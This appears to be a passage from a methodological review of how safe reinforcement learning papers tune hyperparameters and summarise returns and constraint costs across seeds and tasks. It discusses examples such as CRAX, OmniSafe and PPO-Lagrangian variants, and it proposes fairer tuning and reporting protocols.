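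Giving every method the same tuning budget does not ensure a fair comparison if that budget is zero. In their main results, Tomilin and colleagues use one base configuration, with PPO settings taken from the Brax simulation library, which they note were tuned for unconstrained locomotion. These defaults happen to suit FOCOPS but not the PPO-based methods. At the base settings, FOCOPS beats PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push by 50.3 to 25.3. When the clip is set to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian overtakes FOCOPS, with its cost still at 24.9.

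The comparison therefore depends on how many configurations a user can try. The sweep covers 11 configurations of PPO-Lagrangian and 9 of FOCOPS, which has no clipping parameter. The table gives each algorithm's expected best return on Point Push when a user tries a random selection of its configurations without repeats.

| Configurations tried | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 46.4 |
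| 2 | 53.1 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 50.8 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 51.9 |
| All | 81.2 | 53.5 |

FOCOPS is better with one tuning trial, and PPO-Lagrangian is better with two or more. On Reacher Reach, however, FOCOPS stays ahead at one, two, three and five trials. A single ranking without a stated tuning budget would not show these differences.

The table is still somewhat unfair to FOCOPS because the nine configurations leave out its KL coefficient, which controls how far an update moves the policy, much as the clip does. In the separate sweep of safety settings, with longer runs, lowering that coefficient from 1.5 to 0.5 raised the return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2. The choice of hyperparameters to tune can favour one method even when the number of trials is equal.

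### Tuning seeds and test seeds

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) studied tuning and testing on the same seeds and found that the relation between hyperparameters and performance can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. A configuration can therefore overfit to those seeds. They recommend choosing the configuration on one set of seeds and reporting its performance on another.

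This problem is separate from the upward bias in the best of several noisy averages, although the same remedy deals with both. With few tuning seeds, the researcher may also choose the wrong configuration. Fresh test seeds then give an unbiased score for that configuration, but only more tuning seeds can improve the choice.

The second recommendation is to search a broad space with an automatic method instead of by hand. Eimer and colleagues compared several automatic optimisers with hand-tuned settings across a range of algorithms and environments. The automatic search often found better configurations with less compute. It also makes a tuning budget easier to report, because the search space and the number of trials are explicit. A researcher who tunes by hand over several months may not know how many configurations they tried.

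Safe reinforcement learning also needs separate tuning and evaluation seeds for cost. A configuration that looked feasible on three tuning seeds may exceed the cost limit on new ones, so both feasibility and return should be evaluated on the new seeds.

### One configuration for many tasks

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives each algorithm a single configuration for a set of environments, chosen for its average performance across them, and does not allow retuning for each environment. An algorithm that needs a different setting on every task scores badly, even if it could excel when tuned for each one separately.

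Patterson and colleagues built two versions of the benchmark, one from six small control problems and one from the 28 environments of the DeepMind Control suite. They report that repeating the benchmark gave similar conclusions even with few runs per setting. Averaging over environments helps because an unlucky set of seeds on one task has less influence on the choice of setting. To demonstrate the larger version, they compared two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG and found no meaningful difference.

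A shared configuration measures how well an algorithm does without retuning, but it cannot tell a user how much retuning would gain. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) measure that gain in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Let p(h, e) be the normalised score of configuration h on environment e, and let E be the number of environments. The sensitivity is

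(1/E) Σₑ maxₕ p(h, e) − maxₕ (1/E) Σₑ p(h, e).

The first term is the mean score when each task is tuned separately, and the second is the best mean score from one shared configuration. Suppose configuration A scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, while B scores 0.3 and 1.0. Tuning per task gives a mean of 1.0, and the best shared configuration is B, with a mean of 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.35. Sensitivity is never negative, and it is zero when the same configuration is best on every task.

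Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to variants of PPO that normalise observations, rewards or other quantities in different ways. Their results suggest that several apparent improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning. A variant can score higher when tuned for each task and still be a worse choice for someone who must use one setting for all tasks. They also count how many hyperparameters a user must tune to come close to an algorithm's best performance, which distinguishes a method with one sensitive hyperparameter from a method with many.

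### The sensitivity of PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX

The CRAX sweep provides data for applying this measure to a safe algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues varied five settings, one at a time, that the methods share with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used the easiest level of three tasks, with three seeds and runs of 300 million steps. The table gives the returns of PPO-Lagrangian. The score in the last column is the average, over the three tasks, of each return divided by the best return on that task.

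| Configuration | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 33.9 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 0.52 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 31.6 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 0.38 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 34.9 | 51.4 | 82.3 | 0.76 |
| Entropy coefficient 0 | 31.8 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 0.34 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 | 36.4 | 70.1 | 117.3 | 0.95 |
| Discount 0.95 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 49.8 | 0.59 |
| Discount 0.995 | 34.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 0.45 |
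| GAE λ 0.9 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 42.0 | 0.51 |
| GAE λ 0.99 | 34.2 | 21.3 | 46.9 | 0.53 |
| Clip 0.1 | 37.2 | 81.2 | 108.7 | 0.98 |
| Clip 0.2 | 36.2 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 0.83 |

The entropy coefficient sets the size of the bonus for random actions, which encourages exploration. GAE λ controls how the algorithm estimates the advantage of an action and is unrelated to the multiplier, despite the shared symbol. The default has a learning rate of 0.0005, an entropy coefficient of 0.005, a discount of 0.99, a GAE λ of 0.95 and a clip of 0.3.

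Tuning per task gives a mean score of 1, because each task contributes its own best return. The best shared configuration, a clip of 0.1, scores 0.98, so the sensitivity is about 0.02. By this measure, PPO-Lagrangian hardly needs per-task retuning. But the default scores only 0.52, so a user who keeps it loses about half of the available return on average. Changing the clip to 0.1 recovers nearly all of that loss on all three tasks.

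A method can therefore have low sensitivity in this sense and still lose a lot of performance at the default. The next table repeats the calculation for the other methods in the sweep. Each method's returns are divided by its own best return on each task, so the scores cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Default score | Best shared configuration | Its score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
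| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.52 | clip 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| PID version | 0.58 | clip 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| P3O | 0.53 | clip 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| FOCOPS | 0.96 | default | 0.96 | 0.04 |

All four methods have a sensitivity of 0.05 or less, but only FOCOPS has a good default. Tomilin and colleagues describe FOCOPS as the least sensitive method, and these figures support that for a user who changes one setting from its default. Its return on Reacher Reach stayed between 94.8 and 116.8 in the sweep, except when an entropy coefficient of zero reduced it to 22.8. For a user willing to find one good configuration and keep it, the three PPO-based methods are about as easy to transfer between these tasks as FOCOPS.

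The cost results support a stronger robustness claim. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was between 22.8 and 25.6 in 32 of the 33 combinations of configuration and task. The exception was Reacher Reach without an entropy bonus, where it was 32.0. The multiplier kept cost in this range even when the agent had learned almost nothing, as on Point Push, where the return was 4.7 and the cost was 24.6. Cost alone would therefore not show the seventeenfold difference in return.

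The measure needs a rule for infeasible configurations before it can rank constrained methods. The rule makes no difference for PPO-Lagrangian, whose best configuration on every task has a cost below the limit of 25. It matters a great deal for P3O, whose costs at a clip of 0.1 are 25.3 on Point Goal and 25.9 on Point Push. With a strict limit, only two of P3O's 11 configurations are feasible on Point Push, and its best return there falls from 82.1 to 38.0. With a tolerance of one unit, all 11 are feasible and the sensitivity stays at zero.

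### How far to trust the calculation

The effect of the clip on Point Push is very unlikely to be noise, because it also appears in separate runs of PPO-Lagrangian's PID version, which went from 31.4 to 81.4, and of P3O, which went from 34.0 to 82.1. With PPO-Lagrangian alone, even a threefold difference would be uncertain, because there are only three runs at each value and Tomilin and colleagues found a large spread between seeds on this task.

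The three methods' returns at a clip of 0.1 are also very close to one another. If the methods have the same true mean at that clip, the spread of these three-run averages implies a standard deviation between runs of about 1% of the mean. The same calculation gives 26% at the default clip. These estimates are rough because each uses only three averages, and the methods' true means may differ. Still, they suggest that part of the seed variance on Point Push comes from a poor default. If so, researchers would need fewer seeds after fixing the default.

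The sensitivity of 0.02 is much less certain than the improvement from the default. It comes entirely from Reacher Reach, where a clip of 0.1 earned 108.7 and an entropy coefficient of 0.02 earned 117.3. With three seeds and a spread of 18% of the mean (the average spread across CRAX tasks), the 95% interval for this difference extends about 46 points on either side. This uncertainty alone could put the true sensitivity anywhere from zero to about 0.05. It could not make the sensitivity higher, because an entropy coefficient of 0.02, with a mean score of 0.95, would then become the best shared configuration.

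Noise also biases the estimate, because the same runs are used to select the configurations and to score them. Suppose all 11 configurations were truly equal on all three tasks, again with a spread of 18%. On average, the best configuration on each task would look about 17% better than it is, and the best shared configuration only about 10% better, since averaging over three tasks removes some of the noise. The calculation would then give a sensitivity of about 0.06 for an algorithm whose true sensitivity is zero.

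A narrow search can also produce a low sensitivity value. If Tomilin and colleagues had left the clip out of their search, an entropy coefficient of 0.02 would have been best on all three tasks, and the sensitivity would have been exactly zero. If they had also left out the entropy coefficient, a learning rate of 0.001 would have been best on all three, and the sensitivity would still have been zero, with a return of 51.4 on Point Push. This is because the measure compares only the configurations included in the search.

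The sweep varies one setting at a time, so the effect of combining a clip of 0.1 with an entropy coefficient of 0.02 is unknown. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the multiplier's learning rate only at the default clip of 0.3. A smaller clip makes the policy change more slowly, so a given multiplier rate is faster by comparison, and a rate that was safe at 0.3 might cause oscillations at 0.1. The flat cost curves in the sweep of multiplier rates therefore apply to the default clip, which is a poor choice for Point Push.

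One useful check needs no new runs. Choose the configuration on two tasks and score it on the third:

- Point Goal and Point Push favour a clip of 0.1, which scores 0.93 on Reacher Reach.
- Point Goal and Reacher Reach favour an entropy coefficient of 0.02, which scores 0.86 on Point Push.
- Point Push and Reacher Reach favour a clip of 0.1, which scores 1.00 on Point Goal.

The average is 0.93, compared with 0.52 for the default. The choice no longer depends on the runs used to score it, but each score is still divided by the best return on that task, which is a noisy maximum. The improvement therefore transfers to an unseen task, at least among these three. All three come from the easiest level of one benchmark and share one codebase, so the result is little evidence that the improvement would transfer to harder tasks or other implementations.

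### What recent papers disclose

Few recent papers on Lagrangian methods give enough detail to reconstruct the whole tuning process. Tomilin and colleagues come closest, publishing the mean return and cost for every setting. Their two sweeps, with each distinct configuration counted once, amount to 378 runs of 300 million steps and 207 runs of 500 million. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS each received 13 distinct configurations in all, and the PID version and P3O each received 15. Sauté received five, and the sweep tables include none for CRPO, which alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost.

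The main comparison still uses a clip of 0.3 rather than the best settings, which keeps its results free of selection bias. However, the benchmark's ranking, with P3O and FOCOPS in front, therefore applies to configurations that the appendix shows to be poor for most of the methods. Other researchers are likely to take their baseline numbers from the main tables, so a new method tuned on CRAX could beat the published PPO-Lagrangian scores on Point Push just by using a better clip range.

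*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ALGD, whose policy turns random noise into an action through several small corrections. ALGD replaces the usual Lagrangian with an augmented one, which adds a quadratic penalty of strength ρ. The appendix lists ten seeds and one set of hyperparameters, with no task-specific values. It omits the multiplier's step size, which the published algorithm uses and which is among the first numbers anyone reproducing this kind of method would need.

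Cheng and colleagues write that the method remains effective and stable without careful tuning of three settings: ρ, the number of samples used to estimate each correction, and the number of cost critics (networks that predict future cost). They tested ρ on one task and the other two settings on two. The results for ρ are less reassuring, because values between 0.5 and 2 gave the most stable learning, while smaller values left training unstable and much larger ones reduced exploration and performance. The default of 1 can be halved or doubled without leaving the recommended range.

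That range may also move with the reward scale, as the good range of PID gains does. If the rewards and the policy's temperature, which sets how random its actions are, were both ten times as large on an otherwise identical task, the formula would require λ and ρ to be ten times as large too. The good range of ρ would then run from 5 to 20, which does not overlap the original range. Testing ρ on only one task cannot detect this shift.

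Cheng and colleagues gave the off-policy baselines the same number of cost critics as their own method, which rules out one unfair advantage. They also used modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks that speed up training, and argue that comparisons remain valid because every algorithm faces the same tasks. The argument is sound for the environment but doesn't extend to hyperparameters, because a baseline tuned for the original tasks may be badly tuned for the modified ones.

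Zhang and colleagues make the most direct claim about retuning, saying that ADRC avoids the environment-specific retuning that PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods need, because it estimates its observer gain from each run's costs. Such a rule counts as one configuration even though the gain differs between tasks, since the user has nothing to adjust. The remaining settings are ordinary hyperparameters, and the main text does not explain how the team chose their default values.

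One of those settings is c_r, the speed at which the moving target approaches the cost limit. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the default of 0.1 had the lowest violation rate of the five values in the sweep. RacecarGoal is also one of the 12 tasks in the main evaluation, so if the team chose c_r from this sweep, ADRC's result on that task is too favourable. The other 11 tasks can still serve as a test. With PPO, ADRC had fewer violations than PID on all 11, which has a two-sided probability of 0.001 under pure chance. ADRC's advantage over PID's default gains therefore does not depend on RacecarGoal, though tuning those gains could still shrink it.

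In a further comparison with other safe algorithms on two velocity tasks, Zhang and colleagues used three seeds and the same hyperparameters for every algorithm. Identical settings are easy to report and avoid deliberate favouritism, but they give every algorithm an equal chance only if the same values suit all of them. The CRAX results for FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian clearly show that this is not always true.

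Limited tuning also appears in studies that propose no new multiplier. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration, and Tetteh and Fleming chose the number of text prompts from single runs. These papers are too few and too varied in purpose to estimate how common each practice is. They do show that a complete table of final settings can omit how many other settings the researchers tried first and on which tasks, which is the part of the process that matters most for a comparison.

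### A fair protocol and its cost

A fair comparison of tuned methods could work as follows.

1. Before training, the researchers divide the tasks into a tuning set and a test set, and publish a range for every hyperparameter.
2. They draw the same number of random configurations for each method and run all of them on every tuning task. The published default is one of the configurations.
3. They choose the configuration with the best average score among those that meet the cost limit within a stated tolerance.
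4. They train it on the test tasks with new seeds and report only these runs as the main result.

With m methods, k configurations, T tuning tasks and s seeds, followed by T′ test tasks and s′ seeds, the total number of runs is

m(kTs + T′s′).

Tuning three methods, with 20 configurations each, on four tasks and three seeds takes 720 runs. Testing each method on four tasks with 20 seeds adds 240, for a total of 960. At CRAX's 13 minutes per run on Reacher Reach, the comparison would take about nine days on one graphics processor, less than the two weeks of the main CRAX evaluation.

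The time the protocol takes on Safety-Gymnasium depends on the length of training. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on that simulator, so a run of ten million steps takes between 8 and 56 minutes of simulation. At those speeds, 960 such runs would take one machine between six days and five weeks, not counting the time to update the networks. Runs of 500 million steps would take 50 times as long, which makes the protocol impractical for most groups on Safety-Gymnasium.

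Random configurations, which Andrychowicz and colleagues also used, can reveal combinations that varying one hyperparameter at a time would miss. Twenty random draws have an 88% chance of including at least one configuration from the best tenth of the search space, and ten draws have a 65% chance. Three seeds would be too few to judge a configuration on one task, but averaging over four tasks uses 12 runs per configuration. Scoring the chosen configuration on the test seeds then corrects for a lucky choice.

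Giving each method the same number of trials does not prevent bias in the search ranges. Researchers who propose a method usually know which values work and may set a narrow range around them, while giving the baseline a range so wide that most draws fail. Their earlier experiments are then extra tuning that the trial count omits. One remedy is to extend each range by the same factor above and below the method's published default. Another is to have a different team set the ranges, though that team may know one method better than the other.

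Methods with more hyperparameters are harder to tune with the same number of trials. A PID controller has three gains, while the gradient rule has one learning rate, so 20 configurations cover the controller's search space more thinly. This handicap is reasonable because users face the same difficulty. If the inventors have a rule that reduces the three gains to one, or computes them from the episode length and reward scale, they can include it in the method and search only the remaining hyperparameters.

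The same tuning runs can also be used to estimate sensitivity. The researchers would select the best shared configuration and the best one for each tuning task, then rerun both on those four tasks with 20 new seeds. This would take 160 runs per method, or about four more days for all three methods at CRAX's speed. The difference between the two sets of scores estimates the gain from per-task retuning, and using new seeds avoids the bias of selecting and scoring configurations on the same runs.

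### When tuning for each task is realistic

The main objection to a shared configuration is that practitioners tune for each task. An engineer who needs a controller for one warehouse robot has no reason to care whether its settings would also work on a racing car. If a simulator is available and runs are quick, the engineer will try many configurations and use the best. The relevant score for this engineer is the one reached after tuning on that task, and a method that scores higher may be worth the effort of tuning.

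The objection is a good argument for reporting tuned scores, but it does not justify leaving out the tuning budget. An engineer who can run only three trials needs to know what three trials usually achieve, and may prefer a different method from someone who can run a hundred. A table of expected best results for different numbers of trials, like the one for Point Push above, would help both, and it requires no runs beyond those already done for tuning.

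Per-task tuning is also less attractive when training itself can do harm. In a task with 1,000-step episodes, a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a cost limit of 25 per episode, even a run of ten million steps that stayed exactly at the limit would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Twenty such trials would contain five million. These steps are harmless in simulation. Runs on a physical robot would be much shorter, but each rejected configuration would add to the damage, and a paper that reported only the cost of the chosen configuration would leave out most of it.

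## How papers combine results across seeds and tasks

A benchmark with eight methods, eight tasks and ten seeds produces 640 pairs of return and cost. Papers reduce these to a table of means, a count of wins or one score per method. The choice of summary can change which method looks best, even on the same runs. A cost summary that limits the influence of unusual runs may also hide the unsafe ones.

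### Tools from unconstrained reinforcement learning

The most widely used advice on summarizing results comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021). Their case study was Atari 100k, in which an agent has only 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 video games. They trained several published algorithms 100 times per game, then repeatedly sampled from those runs, taking as few as the original papers had used. The median score varied so much between samples that some published scores were far above or below the typical sample's median. Much of two algorithms' reported improvement over an older one came from more generous scoring rules, such as using the maximum score instead of the final one.

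Agarwal and colleagues recommend three summaries in place of a bare mean or median. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the normalised scores, pooled across all runs and tasks. It varies less between samples than the median, and one task with very high scores cannot dominate it. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. If two methods' curves cross, which method ranks higher depends on the threshold. The probability of improvement is the share of pairs in which one method's run scores higher than another's, computed over all pairs of runs on the same task and then averaged over tasks.

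The last two can be computed only from the score of every run. In the ten-seed comparison on SafetyPointCircle1, the gradient rule's mean and standard deviation are consistent with one failed run and nine runs at 45.0, or with two failed runs and eight at 46.7. If PID returns follow a normal distribution with the reported 46.10 ± 0.96, PID's probability of improvement over the gradient rule is 89% with one failed run and 41% with two.

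"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends using a stratified bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in the summary score. The method draws runs with replacement within each task, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the confidence interval. Because the method never draws new tasks, the interval describes uncertainty only about results on the tasks in the benchmark.

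Agarwal and colleagues found percentile bootstrap intervals too narrow with three runs per task. On a single task, the chance of drawing the lowest of three runs three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% interval for the mean extends from the lowest run to the highest. For normally distributed scores, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time, whereas the t-interval is wide enough to reach 95%. Pooling many tasks raises coverage for a mean, but only to about 89% with three runs each.

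### Unsafe runs in the discarded quarter

The interquartile mean summarizes a typical run's return well when a few runs are unusually good or bad. For cost, however, the top quarter it discards contains the least safe runs. If eight of ten runs have a cost of 20 and two have a cost of 90, the mean is 34 and the interquartile mean is 20. With a cost limit of 25, the method is infeasible by the mean but feasible by the interquartile mean.

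Pooling tasks can hide even more violations. With ten runs on each of eight tasks, the calculation drops the 20 highest costs, so a method could violate the limit in every run on two tasks without affecting the result. Dropping the 20 lowest costs does not compensate for this, because a very safe run on one task does not make an unsafe run on another any less unsafe.

The other tools adapt better to cost. A performance profile for cost would plot the share of runs above each cost, so its value at the limit d would be the share of infeasible runs. Agarwal and colleagues also describe an optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. The equivalent for cost is the average of max(0, cost − d), which counts each violation in proportion to its size and does not reward runs for staying further below the limit.

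### When the average is feasible but many runs are not

Three results from Spoor and colleagues' comparison of multiplier updates illustrate the problem with judging results by their mean. Each is an average over the last 5% of training with ten seeds, and the cost limit is 25. The last three columns assume that costs across runs are roughly normally distributed, with the reported mean and standard deviation.

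| Task and update rule | Mean cost | Verdict on the mean | Runs above 25 | Runs above 26 | Runs above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, gradient | 19.94 ± 7.73 | feasible | 26% | 22% | 10% |
| Point Circle, PID | 23.37 ± 6.63 | feasible | 40% | 35% | 16% |
| Point Goal, gradient | 25.52 ± 0.56 | violation | 82% | 20% | almost none |

The only configuration that counts as a violation has a mean cost 2% over the limit, and it is also the only one whose runs almost never exceed 30. The violation is probably real, since the 95% interval for its mean is 25.1 to 25.9, but few users would care about half a unit of cost. A user who trains one agent with either of the feasible configurations is much more likely to get one that is well over the limit.

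Papers should therefore also report the share of feasible seeds with a binomial interval, to show how little ten seeds can establish about reliability. For 8 feasible runs out of 10, the exact 95% interval is 44% to 97%. The lower end is the true share at which 8 or more runs would be feasible 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the share at which 8 or fewer would be. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, is 49% to 94%. Even with 16 feasible runs out of 20, the exact interval is 56% to 94%.

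The share of feasible seeds also has a weakness, because it treats a cost of 25.1 like a cost of 90. By the normal calculation, about two of ten runs of the Point Goal configuration would be feasible at a limit of 25, and about eight at 26. Reporting the share both at the limit and at a stated tolerance would reveal this sensitivity to the limit.

Spoor and colleagues note that a method with a good average may still produce runs that violate the constraint, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. Their results suggest that the answer depends on the task. On Point Circle, the gradient rule trained with a limit of 10 had a cost of 9.61 ± 2.43, so almost no run would exceed the looser limit of 25. Its return was 42.4, compared with 41.8 at the looser limit. On Point Goal, tightening the limit reduced the return from 22.8 to 6.6.

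### Filtered points and unclear spreads in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the distribution of all episodic costs during training, rather than only the average, for several algorithms on four tasks, using five seeds. The developers judge stability by the largest violation and by how often the cost stays below the limit. These are sensible for safety, but the plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which changes both measures.

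The effect of this filter depends on how common bad episodes are. Suppose a share p of episodes has one high cost and all the others have the same low cost. The bad episodes then lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, whatever the size of the high cost. This exceeds 3 when p is below 10%, so the filter removes all the bad episodes in that case and otherwise keeps them all. The plot for a method that fails disastrously in 9% of its episodes would therefore show none of those failures. With five seeds of equal length, the filter could remove all the failures of a seed that failed in just under half of its episodes.

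The developers conclude that PID control markedly reduces the extremes of PPO-Lagrangian. But after filtering, the highest remaining cost can be at most three standard deviations above the mean, so comparing the extremes is partly comparing the spreads. The plots can support the claim that costs are less spread out under PID control, but they can't show how bad the worst episode was under either method.

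The spreads in OmniSafe's benchmark table are also hard to interpret. For PPO-Lagrangian, the standard deviation of cost is larger than the mean on all eight navigation tasks. On Point Goal at level 1, for example, the cost is 25.80 ± 34.99. Since cost cannot be negative, the distribution must be strongly skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. The calculation used for Point Circle would fail here because it assumes a normal distribution.

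These figures also cannot all be standard deviations over five seeds. The standard deviation of five non-negative values is at most √5, or 2.24, times their mean, and it reaches that limit when four of them are zero. P3O's cost on Point Goal at level 2 is 65.84 ± 195.76, a ratio of 2.97, which requires at least nine values. The mean navigation costs of PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS are also all multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each were an average of 50 whole numbers. The table most likely pools ten test episodes from each of five seeds.

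For the PID version, the table gives a cost of 23.50 ± 1.22 on Car Goal at level 2. That spread is implausibly small for single episodes with random layouts, so it probably describes the variation between seed averages. If so, the ± symbol stands for two different quantities. The PID version has the smaller ± value on all eight navigation tasks, but the difference may come partly or wholly from how the developers calculated the values, rather than from greater stability.

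The table also lists a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 for 10 of the 16 navigation results from methods that end an episode when its cost reaches the limit. Every test episode in these 10 results reached the limit and stopped early. The results are feasible under the usual rule of "at or below 25" and infeasible under a rule of "below 25", but neither label shows that the robot never completed a full episode.

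### Wins and safe tasks in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues summarise the CRAX results with two measures, both of which count a method as feasible if its mean cost is strictly below 25. A method wins when it has the highest return among feasible methods, and P3O has the most wins. PPO-Lagrangian has the highest safety percentage, which is the share of task and level combinations in which a method is feasible.

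Both numbers ignore the size of the differences, so the next table adds a third summary, a mean score calculated from the same published means. For each combination, a feasible method scores its return divided by the best feasible return, and an infeasible method scores zero. The mean score is the average over all combinations except Spider Lift at Level 3, where no feasible method learned to walk. The columns marked "26" treat a method as feasible if its mean cost is at most 26.

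| Method | Wins | Wins, 26 | Safe | Safe, 26 | Mean score | Mean score, 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 96% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| PID version | 1 | 1 | 79% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| P3O | 8 | 8 | 71% | 79% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 5 | 83% | 92% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 58% | 79% | 0.32 | 0.43 |

P3O wins four times as often as PPO-Lagrangian, but their mean scores are almost equal, and allowing costs one unit over the limit reverses their order. FOCOPS comes second on wins but fourth on mean score because it does very well on navigation but hardly learns to walk. CRPO benefits most from this tolerance because five of its ten infeasible results have a cost between 25.0 and 25.9.

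Some of the wins are so narrow that new seeds could easily produce a different winner. P3O wins Spider Lift at Level 3 with a return of 0.1, while the other feasible methods have 0.0. It wins Walker Pathway at Level 1 with a return less than 2% above PPO-Lagrangian's, on a task where the ten-seed interval extends about 30% to either side.

Even ordinary PPO stays within the limit on three combinations: Walker Pathway at Levels 1 and 2, and Humanoid Height at Level 1. It wins two of them. A method can pass all three without any means of controlling cost, so they raise every method's safety percentage. Sauté, for instance, is safe on 25% of all combinations but on only 14% of the other 21. Without the three combinations that PPO passes and Spider Lift at Level 3, P3O drops to six wins, tied with FOCOPS.

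A high safety percentage can also reflect an agent that does very little. In 5 of its 23 feasible combinations, PPO-Lagrangian earned less than a quarter of the best feasible return. A single task can also change the percentage a lot. At Level 1, the PID version is safe on 100% of tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on 88%, but the gap comes from one task, where PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 25.3.

The best summary depends on the reader's purpose. Someone with a hard limit and no chance to retrain would give most weight to the safety percentage. Someone choosing a method for one known task should use that task's row instead of any of the three summaries. The mean score suits a user who faces an unknown task and wants a reasonable return within the limit. However, calculating it requires choosing how to treat infeasible results, and the tolerance columns show that this choice determines which method ranks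 first.

### The final policy, the best checkpoint and the whole of training

Papers also differ in which part of a run they score. Tomilin and colleagues test the final policy on 128 episodes, whereas Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training. The average depends less on where in an oscillation training stops, but it may not match any policy the run produced. If the cost swings evenly between 10 and 40, the average is 25, although most policies in that window are far from the limit.

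Choosing the best checkpoint introduces the same upward bias as choosing the best of several configurations. For constrained methods, it can also make a policy that violates the cost limit appear to satisfy it. If the true cost is 30 at every checkpoint and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, each checkpoint has a 16% chance of measuring below a limit of 25. Among 20 checkpoints with independent errors, the chance that at least one appears feasible is 97%. A user can reasonably keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one if its reported score comes from new episodes.

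A final score leaves out violations during training. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, Tomilin and colleagues found that P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version all exceeded the cost limit during training but satisfied it at the end. P3O's cost exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training. Of the four methods compared, P3O learned fastest on average and had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. Although P3O has the most wins, it is therefore a poor choice when violations during training can do harm.

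OmniSafe's developers reach nearly the opposite judgement, describing P3O as conservative and PPO-Lagrangian as radical because P3O's costs crossed the limit less often during training. The two studies use different tasks and settings, so both descriptions may be accurate. They also use different measures. Cumulative violation accounts for the size of each violation, which the frequency of crossings leaves out. The filter in the OmniSafe plots also removes the most extreme points.

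Averaging costs across seeds before computing the violation can hide an unsafe seed. If the cost limit is 25 and two seeds have costs of 10 and 40 at the same point in training, their average cost is 25 and the violation is zero. Computing the violation for each seed first gives 0 and 15, which average to 7.5.

### How often and by how much

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separate the frequency of violations from their size. They study agents that adapt to a new task from their history of interaction without any change to the network's weights. Their method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier that rises or falls after each test episode. The cost limit varies between tests, so a low mean cost can hide frequent violations where the limit is tight. They therefore report the violation rate and the mean excess cost, which are related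 by

mean excess = (share of episodes above the limit) × (average excess in those episodes).

On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the limit in 18% of episodes and the baseline, Safe AD, in 36%. Both had a mean excess of about 2.2 because A-Lag's violations were twice as large, at about 12 units each compared with 6. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag violated the limit more often (16% against 12%), but its mean excess was lower because its violations were smaller, at about 13 units each compared with 20. Which method looks safer on HalfCheetah therefore depends on whether a paper reports the violation rate or the mean excess.

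Kwon and colleagues trained only three seeds, but they report each seed's results in an appendix and state how often the main comparison holds. A-Lag had the lower mean cost in all three seeds on two of the five environments and in two of three seeds on the others, for a total of 12 of 15 cases. If the cases were independent and the methods equally good, a result at least this favourable to A-Lag would occur about 2% of the time. The means alone would show a lower cost for A-Lag in all five environments, which would make its advantage look more consistent than it was across individual seeds.

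Individual results take very little space to publish. The main CRAX comparison has 1,920 runs, so a file listing each run's final return and cost would contain 3,840 numbers. With that file, a reader could choose a tolerance, calculate the share of feasible seeds, draw a performance profile for cost, and check whether the runs with the highest returns were also the unsafe ones.
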